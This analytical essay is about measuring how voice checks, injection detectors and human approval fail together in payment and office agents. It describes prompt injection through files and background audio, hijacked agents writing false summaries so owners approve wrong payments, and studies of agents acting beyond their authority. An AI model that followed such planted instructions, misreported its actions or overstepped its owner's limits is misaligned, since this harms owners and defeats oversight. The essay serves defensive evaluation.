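Suppose one check wrongly accepts 5% of attacks and another wrongly accepts 10%. If the checks fail independently, 0.5% of attacks pass both. If every attack that passes the first check also passes the second, 5% pass both, ten times as many. If the second check catches every attack that the first accepts, none pass both. The separate error rates are consistent with any combined rate from 0% to 5%.

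The independence assumption matters much less in the worked example for the t-DCF, because the verifier accepts most fakes anyway. If the two checks fail independently, 3% of fakes pass both, and the highest possible rate is 5%. The total cost is 0.063 under independence and between 0.028 and 0.074 across every possible overlap in all three classes. Without the countermeasure it is 0.321, so the bank should install the countermeasure whatever the overlap. The assumption is riskier when a designer expects each of two checks to stop most attacks, because multiplying their acceptance rates then makes the pair look far better than either check alone.

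An operator who has only the separate rates can use the lower one as a cautious estimate, since any attack that passes both checks must pass the stricter one. This works only if both rates were measured on the same attacks.

### Evidence from voice systems

In 2023 Kinnunen and colleagues kept the assumption but also measured how far it was from the truth. They ran five verifiers and three countermeasures on the data from the 2022 challenge for complete systems, and calculated the correlation between the two scores within each class. For spoofs, the results depended mainly on the countermeasure:

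| Countermeasure | EER alone | Correlation with the five verifiers' scores on spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 3.41% | −0.40 to −0.36 |
| AASIST | 0.65% | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| Detector based on a pretrained speech model | 1.08% | −0.26 to −0.15 |

With AASIST, fakes that sounded more like the owner also tended to score higher for sounding human, so multiplication probably understates the risk. With the other two countermeasures, closer imitations tended to score lower for sounding human, so multiplication probably overstates the risk. No single correction would therefore suit every pair.

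The correlation also varied by attack. For AASIST and one of the verifiers, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.47. If scores followed a bell curve and the two checks accepted 5% and 10% of attacks, correlations of this size would have the following effect:

| Correlation between scores | Attacks that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.06% |
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.37 | 1.4% |
| 0.47 | 1.8% |

These figures are rough because real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, and a correlation across all fakes may not hold among the few that score high enough to pass.

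Kinnunen and colleagues defend the assumption of independence by noting that their t-EER results are consistent with the separate EERs. This defence is weak because they calculate the t-EER by multiplying separate error rates, so it would be the same whatever the correlation. With one verifier, for example, the t-EER was 1.18% for AASIST and 0.95% for the detector based on a pretrained model. The true gap between the detectors is probably wider, because on spoofs AASIST's scores were positively correlated with that verifier's, while the other detector's were negatively correlated with them.

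For genuine attempts by the owner, all the correlations were positive, between 0.06 and 0.32. This overlap helps the operator because fewer owners are rejected overall. If the checks reject 3% and 2% of owners, 4.94% fail at least one check when the failures are independent, compared with 3% when they overlap completely.

Pooling fakes from different cloning systems can make the two checks dependent, even if they are independent for each system. Suppose half of all fakes come from a good system, whose output passes the first check 9% of the time and the second 18%, and half come from a poor one, with rates of 1% and 2%. The average rates are 5% and 10%, so 0.5% of fakes would pass both checks if the checks were independent across the pool. In fact 0.82% would pass both, and a criminal who used only the good system would succeed 1.62% of the time.

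A fake that fools the verifier may not fool the countermeasure. *ASVspoof 2019: A large-scale public database of synthesized, converted and replayed speech* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) reports that A04, the attack in the development data that was most effective against the verifier, was easy for one baseline countermeasure to detect but the second hardest for another. The two countermeasures used the same kind of classifier with different acoustic features.

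### Attacks aimed at both checks

*Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter-based attack on voice authentication that can be configured to defeat both checks together. In 2024, Wang and colleagues included such filters in ASVspoof 5. One attack there, A30, combines a filter against the countermeasure with one against the verifier.

Kurnaz and colleagues published results for each attack, which allow a comparison of the same cloned speech with and without a filter. The figures are SPF-EERs, calculated from each system's combined score:

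| Cloned speech | Target of the filter | Separately trained detectors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A17 | No filter | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| A17 | Countermeasure (A18) | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| A17 | Both (A30) | 20.3% | 16.7% |
| A22 | No filter | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| A22 | Verifier (A31) | 16.5% | 12.7% |
| A26 | No filter | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| A26 | Verifier (A27) | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The A17 results are consistent with A30 weakening both checks, but a combined score can't show which check failed. Joint training cut error rates by a half to three-quarters for unfiltered speech, but by only about a fifth to a quarter for filtered speech.

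A filter aimed at one check may also affect the other. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that a countermeasure sharing an encoder with its verifier had an EER of 4.97% on A31, which carries a filter aimed at the verifier, and 3.60% on all attacks pooled. This is weak evidence that the filter affects the countermeasure, because the underlying clone may be harder than average to detect. The highest EER the paper highlights, 7.74%, was for A28, an ordinary clone from YourTTS with no filter. A28 was also the hardest attack for both of Kurnaz and colleagues' systems, with SPF-EERs of 23.5% and 24.2%. An attacker may therefore need only a good clone, without a specialised filter.

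If the countermeasure is strong enough, it matters much less whether the two checks fail independently. The vendor's paper *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that the vendor's detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 ASVspoof 5 attacks, including those with both kinds of filter. At that rate, no more than 0.1% of those fakes could pass both checks, however strongly the errors were related. But the attacks are from 2024, and nobody tuned them against this detector.

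### Shared failures in an agent

An agent's safeguards may have less in common than two audio detectors. A voice check examines a recording, an injection detector examines text, and a signed approval depends on a person and a key. But each check is useful against only some attacks:

| Attack | Voice check | Injection detector | Signed approval on a separate phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice asks for a payment | May accept the clone | Finds no planted text | The owner sees an unexpected request |
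| An invoice contains a hidden instruction | Accepts the owner's real voice | May miss the instruction | The owner sees the stranger's name, if the card is accurate |
| An attacker controls the phone, which is also the microphone | May accept faked audio | Finds no planted text | The attacker may be able to approve the payment |

If the voice check accepts 3% of clones and the detector misses 10% of injected instructions, multiplying the two rates gives 0.3%, which is not the success rate of any real attack. Clones get through 3% of the time and injected instructions 10% of the time before anyone asks the owner for approval.

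The worst arrangement gives one agent several jobs that should check one another, such as interpreting the request, writing the summary the owner sees, and making the payment. An injected instruction that takes over the agent at the first step can also control the other two. If 10% of injected instructions take over the agent, and owners approve 5% of wrong payments when the summary is accurate, multiplying these rates gives an attack success rate of 0.5%. The true rate could be close to 10%, because a compromised agent can write that the money is going to the plumber, which leaves the owner no reason to refuse. Even the cautious estimate of 5% would be too low, because it came from tests with accurate summaries.

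This is why trusted rendering helped careful approvers so much in Kodathala and colleagues' tests. A second language model that reads the same hostile text as the agent may be a poor safeguard for a similar reason, so AgentDojo does not use one as the judge.

### Measuring joint acceptance

To measure dependence, a tester has to send the same attacks through every check and record every decision. In normal use a tandem stops at the first rejection, so the tester must keep the later checks running after an earlier one has rejected the attack. For an agent, the person approving the action should see the summary that the agent actually produced during that attack. The results for two checks might look like this invented example:

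| | Second check accepts | Second check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check accepts | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| First check rejects | 820 | 8,680 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The separate error rates are again 5% and 10%, but 1.8% of attacks pass both checks, instead of the 0.5% expected if the checks failed independently. The second check accepts 36% of the attacks that get past the first. The tester should repeat the count for each kind of attack, because pooled results can hide a kind that regularly passes both checks. A similar count for genuine requests would show how many are wrongly blocked by at least one check.

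Speech researchers could do this with little extra work. In ASVspoof 5, teams that entered complete systems could submit separate speaker and spoofing scores along with the final score. Wang and colleagues used these pairs to calculate the t-EER, which again assumes independence. Anyone with the same scores could instead choose a threshold for each check and count the fakes that pass both.

Testing the two checks together takes more attacks than testing each separately. If 5 out of 1,000 attacks pass both checks, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.16% and 1.2%. With 50 out of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.37% and 0.66%. Multiplying the separate rates would give a precise-looking answer from far fewer trials, but it assumes that the checks fail independently, which is what the test should measure.

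### Scoring only the final decision

The a-DCF can be used whether or not the two checks fail independently, because its three error rates are measured on what the complete system accepts and rejects, and so already include any overlap between the checks' errors. This means somebody has to assemble and test the whole system. Separate suppliers can't each measure their own part and combine the results later.

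The a-DCF also loses some diagnostic information. In the example above, it would include the 1.8% of attacks that got through but would not show that the second check was much weaker against attacks that had passed the first. Kurnaz and colleagues say that tracing an error to one check is "effectively impossible" when a single network does both jobs. The three-class design described earlier keeps some of this information because it has separate outputs for a stranger and a fake.

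An evaluator can keep the benefits of both approaches by scoring the final decision and also saving each check's decision. If most of the 180 successful attacks involved a false summary written by the agent, the operator should have a trusted component write the summary instead. A better injection detector might stop some of those attacks, but the owner would still be approving actions based on the agent's own description.

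## Whether recognising the principal shows that the action was authorised

Even if the two voice checks made no mistakes, they would still let some unauthorised payments through. In their survey of agents that take in sound, Wang and colleagues note that hearing an instruction does not establish whether the speaker was addressing the agent or had the authority to give the instruction. For example, an owner who tells her husband to "send the payment" would pass both checks even though she was not speaking to the agent.

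Speech researchers have no class for this case, because they count every attempt by the true speaker as one the system should accept. An agent can do something its owner did not authorise in at least four ways while she is present and genuine:

| What goes wrong | Checks that could detect it | How an evaluator would label the action |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody plants an instruction in a file or in background sound | Injection detector, separation of sound sources, approval of the exact action | Unauthorised, unless the owner told the agent to follow what it found |
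| The agent or an attacker reuses an old approval | Single-use approvals that expire | Unauthorised, if a log shows that the approval was already spent |
| The agent misunderstands a request | A clarifying question, written limits | Depends on how the labeller reads the request |
| Somebody misleads or hurries the owner into approving | An accurate approval card, a limit on the number of requests | Depends on whether her approval was informed |

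### Planted instructions

*Piggybacking on Perception*, published in July 2026, introduced AudioAgentSecurity, a test set for attacks that play while the real user is talking. It contains 2,160 attack samples across eight everyday scenarios and ten kinds of attack. The researchers tested 11 agents with simulated tools and counted an attack as successful if the agent followed the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. A language model helped judge the results, so some labels may be wrong.

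Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average attack success rate, 69.10%, compared with an average of 49.37% across all 11 agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 26.95%, but it completed only 42% of users' requests even when nobody attacked it, while Gemini 3 Pro completed 93%. Flash-Lite may have resisted some attacks only because it was bad at following spoken instructions.

The researchers' defence does not need an enrolled voice. It separates the recording into a main track and a quieter one, then compares the voices on the two tracks. If they seem to belong to different people, it transcribes the quieter track and blocks the request if the transcript contains a possible command. The defence detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the kind of attack. Averaged over the ten kinds, it cut the attack success rate from 49.4% to 13.9%.

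The defence compares the two voices only with each other, so it can detect a second speaker but cannot identify which one is the owner. A visitor who spoke alone would presumably pass the check. The researchers also expect the defence to be less reliable against a recording or a good clone of the user's own voice.

Its other weakness is that it often blocks harmless requests when people are talking in the background. The researchers mixed 200 harmless requests with each of six kinds of background noise. The defence wrongly blocked no more than 1.5% of requests at a station, in traffic, on a bus or in a park, but it blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. Suppose that one request in 1,000 carries an attack and that the defence stops attacks equally well everywhere. The defence is then worth having on a bus if a successful attack does more than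 about 28 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. The attack would have to do about 390 times as much harm in the cafeteria and 990 times as much in the meeting room. Asking the user to confirm a suspicious request would be less disruptive than blocking it, but still a nuisance in a long meeting.

A recording with two speakers can contain two requests, one genuine and one planted, so an evaluator has to label each action separately. The label also depends on what the user asked for. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), a file contains a memo followed by a request to create a second file. Creating the second file is unauthorised if the user only asks what the first one says, but authorised if she also asks the agent to complete the task it describes. The text is the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the file cannot distinguish them.

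If an attacker has tampered with the speech recogniser, as in *You Are the Trigger*, the agent may receive words that the owner never said, even though her voice is genuine.

### Reused approvals and misunderstood requests

An evaluator needs a record of the agent's past actions to recognise a reused approval. With that record, the label is usually clear, since an owner who approved one payment of £200 did not approve a second. The label is less clear when the owner has given a standing permission, such as "pay the cleaner as usual", and the cleaner sends two bills in one week.

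An agent can also act without authority because it misunderstands a request, even when no attacker is involved. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 harmless office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model changed something or sent a message without authority. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks, where the instructions told the model to ask a question instead of guessing. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. Many agents pick one without asking. In a follow-up test with three models, requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals achieved fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

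A second model that reviews the agent's actions may not know the owner's limits either. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54–93% of the 143 actions that the test's answer key put outside the user's authority. Most of these apparent failures came from missing information. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When the researchers repeated the decisions with the rules added to the request, the share approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

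### Approvals given in error

An owner can also approve an action that she would have refused if she had understood it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that describes only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

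Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
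| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of the combined effect may have helped too, but with 20 people per prompt the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

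The fullest prompt also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. If 1% of requests were unsafe, the fullest prompt would be better than the short description only when approving an unsafe request was at least 19 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, ignoring the extra time. People might also do worse in real use, where unsafe requests are rare and approving becomes a habit, as earlier research on security warnings found.

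*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that letting people write their own rules did not help them block an agent's excessive actions. In the study, 113 people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of those seven, while people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked 40%. The rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

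In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when an agent is deceiving them. In the study, 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and made the agent's claim easy to check. Supervising an agent can still be useful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervision helped participants avoid manipulative websites, but it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

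High approval rates alone are weak evidence of carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, but if nearly all the requests were reasonable, a careful user would approve at least that many. Reports of damage are more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear (some cases involved both).

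An attacker can also wear people down with repeated requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this worked 45% to 60% of the time even against their own system, ASU. They used a simulated approver, so the figures don't show how often real people would give in.

These approvals are awkward to label because the owner did say yes. A sensible rule is that an informed approval authorises the action, even if the action goes beyond the original task, but an approval based on a false or seriously incomplete description does not. Yan's prompts described the actions accurately, and between 84% and 100% of participants shown a request to call the airport about their flight approved it. The call would be authorised under this rule, but Yan counts it as excessive because the task did not require it. Yan therefore separates what the task allowed from what the person wanted.

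### Adding a fourth class

Supporters of a speech-style metric can reply that these cases simply need a class of their own, which Shim and colleagues' general formula allows. The action-dependent cost would become

cost(*a*) = Cmiss × πgen × Pmiss
 + Cother(*a*) × πother × Pother
 + Cforged(*a*) × πforged × Pforged
 + Cunauth(*a*) × πunauth × Punauth

The new term covers unauthorised actions that reach the agent while the genuine owner is using it. πunauth is their asserted prior, Punauth is the share the safeguard lets through, and Cunauth(*a*) is the cost of carrying one out. Planted instructions that arrive during the owner's session belong in this term, so an evaluator must remove them from the forged class to avoid counting them twice.

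A safeguard that examines only the voice cannot distinguish this class from genuine requests, so Punauth equals 1 − Pmiss. The safeguard therefore lets through more unauthorised actions as it gets better at recognising its owner, just as a verifier accepts more perfect clones as it improves.

Suppose that 97.9% of requests are authorised, 1% come from other people, 0.1% are forged and 1% are unauthorised actions in the owner's session. Refusing an authorised request costs 1, and carrying out any of the others costs 100. The voice checks have the error rates from the t-DCF worked example, rejecting 4.94% of owners and accepting 1.94% of strangers and 3% of fakes. The second column adds an owner who reviews every remaining request and decides as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the fullest prompt:

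| Source of cost | Voice checks alone | Voice checks and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised requests refused | 0.0484 | 0.1802 |
| Other people's requests carried out | 0.0194 | 0.0047 |
| Forged requests carried out | 0.0030 | 0.0007 |
| Unauthorised actions in the owner's session | 0.9506 | 0.2297 |
| Total | 1.0214 | 0.4153 |

The voice checks alone appear to have a cost of only 0.07 if the fourth class is left out. Including it raises their cost to slightly above 0.979, the cost of refusing every request. Adding owner approval cuts the total cost by more than half, even though the agent then refuses nearly four times as many authorised requests. These priors are invented, and the calculation assumes that the owner's decisions are independent of the voice checks, but the example shows that adding a class is easy and can change which safeguard looks best.

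### When labellers disagree

Deciding which actions belong in the new class is harder, because labellers may agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether a broad instruction allowed the action.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people how far a shopping agent could go without checking with them. They judged 270 cases that varied in the product's suitability, the evidence about it, its price and the returns policy. Agreement was low. Even when everything favoured the purchase, 37 of 63 judgements were against letting the agent buy without asking.

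Labellers seem to agree more when somebody has written down the rules. In the table, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

| Source | Basis for the labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | A written policy and evidence of permission | 0.91 |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | An office request and the agent's resulting changes | 0.63 |
| Shimizu and colleagues | Each person's own view of what the agent may buy | About 0.25 |

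The figures come from different statistics and different kinds of labels, so only large differences between them are meaningful. In the office tasks, the three labellers reached no majority on 28 of 106 changes. On the other 78, the majority label matched the benchmark's answer 72 times.

Benchmark designers can raise agreement between judges by specifying a forbidden action in advance. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a human and an AI judge agreed on 97 of 100 labels. In one of the disagreements, a performer had asked an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought the additions went beyond the request, while the AI judge treated them as harmless context because the forbidden action was sending the performer's full records.

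Another option is to drop doubtful cases. *AURA-Eval* (2026) removed eight of 251 sampled items, four of them because the scenario was ambiguous, and then removed similar scenarios from the benchmark. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but an authorisation test that did the same would lose the requests that agents are most likely to get wrong.

### One instruction, two labels

In one task used by Yang and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. Some of those files belong to the user's colleague, and the user does not say whose files the agent may delete, so careful people could disagree about whether the user authorised deleting the colleague's files.

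One labeller could reasonably mark deleting the colleague's files as authorised, because the files fit the user's description of what to delete and teams often share responsibility for clearing up. Another could mark it as unauthorised, because people do not normally delete a colleague's work without asking and there is no sign in the request that the user meant to. The deletion is labelled unauthorised in the benchmark's answer key.

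Suppose an evaluator has 200 requests like this. Both labellers call 100 authorised and 80 unauthorised, and they disagree about the other 20. Two invented safeguards each refuse 5 of the 100 and let through 4 of the 80. Safeguard X allows all 20 disputed actions and safeguard Y refuses them all. If unauthorised actions make up 10% of requests and cost ten times as much as a wrong refusal, the results are:

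| Safeguard | Labels for the disputed actions | Authorised actions refused | Unauthorised actions allowed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Authorised | 4.2% | 5.0% | 0.088 |
| X | Unauthorised | 5.0% | 24.0% | 0.285 |
| Y | Authorised | 20.8% | 5.0% | 0.238 |
| Y | Unauthorised | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.085 |

X is much better under one labeller's interpretation, and Y is much better under the other's. More test cases would make the cost estimates more precise but wouldn't show which labeller is right.

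When Yang and colleagues wrote the missing rules into the requests and reran all the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an action outside the user's authority. But the researchers took the rules from the answer key, and an ordinary user would have to think of them beforehand.

The evaluator could instead label the disputed actions "ask first", which is probably what a good assistant would do before deleting a colleague's files. Labellers can also disagree about whether asking is necessary. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, they agreed that it was in only 10 of the 13 tasks that the benchmark called ambiguous.

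The principal is the best person to ask whether an action was authorised. Shimizu and colleagues found that a simple model trained on a person's own answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of about 72%, compared with 30% to 68% for models trained on other people's answers. Some of the disagreement between people therefore seems to reflect real differences in what they want. An evaluator who needs one test for many customers cannot use each customer's own labels, but can calculate the cost under both readings of the disputed labels. If the same safeguard has the lower cost each time, the choice of safeguard doesn't depend on those labels.
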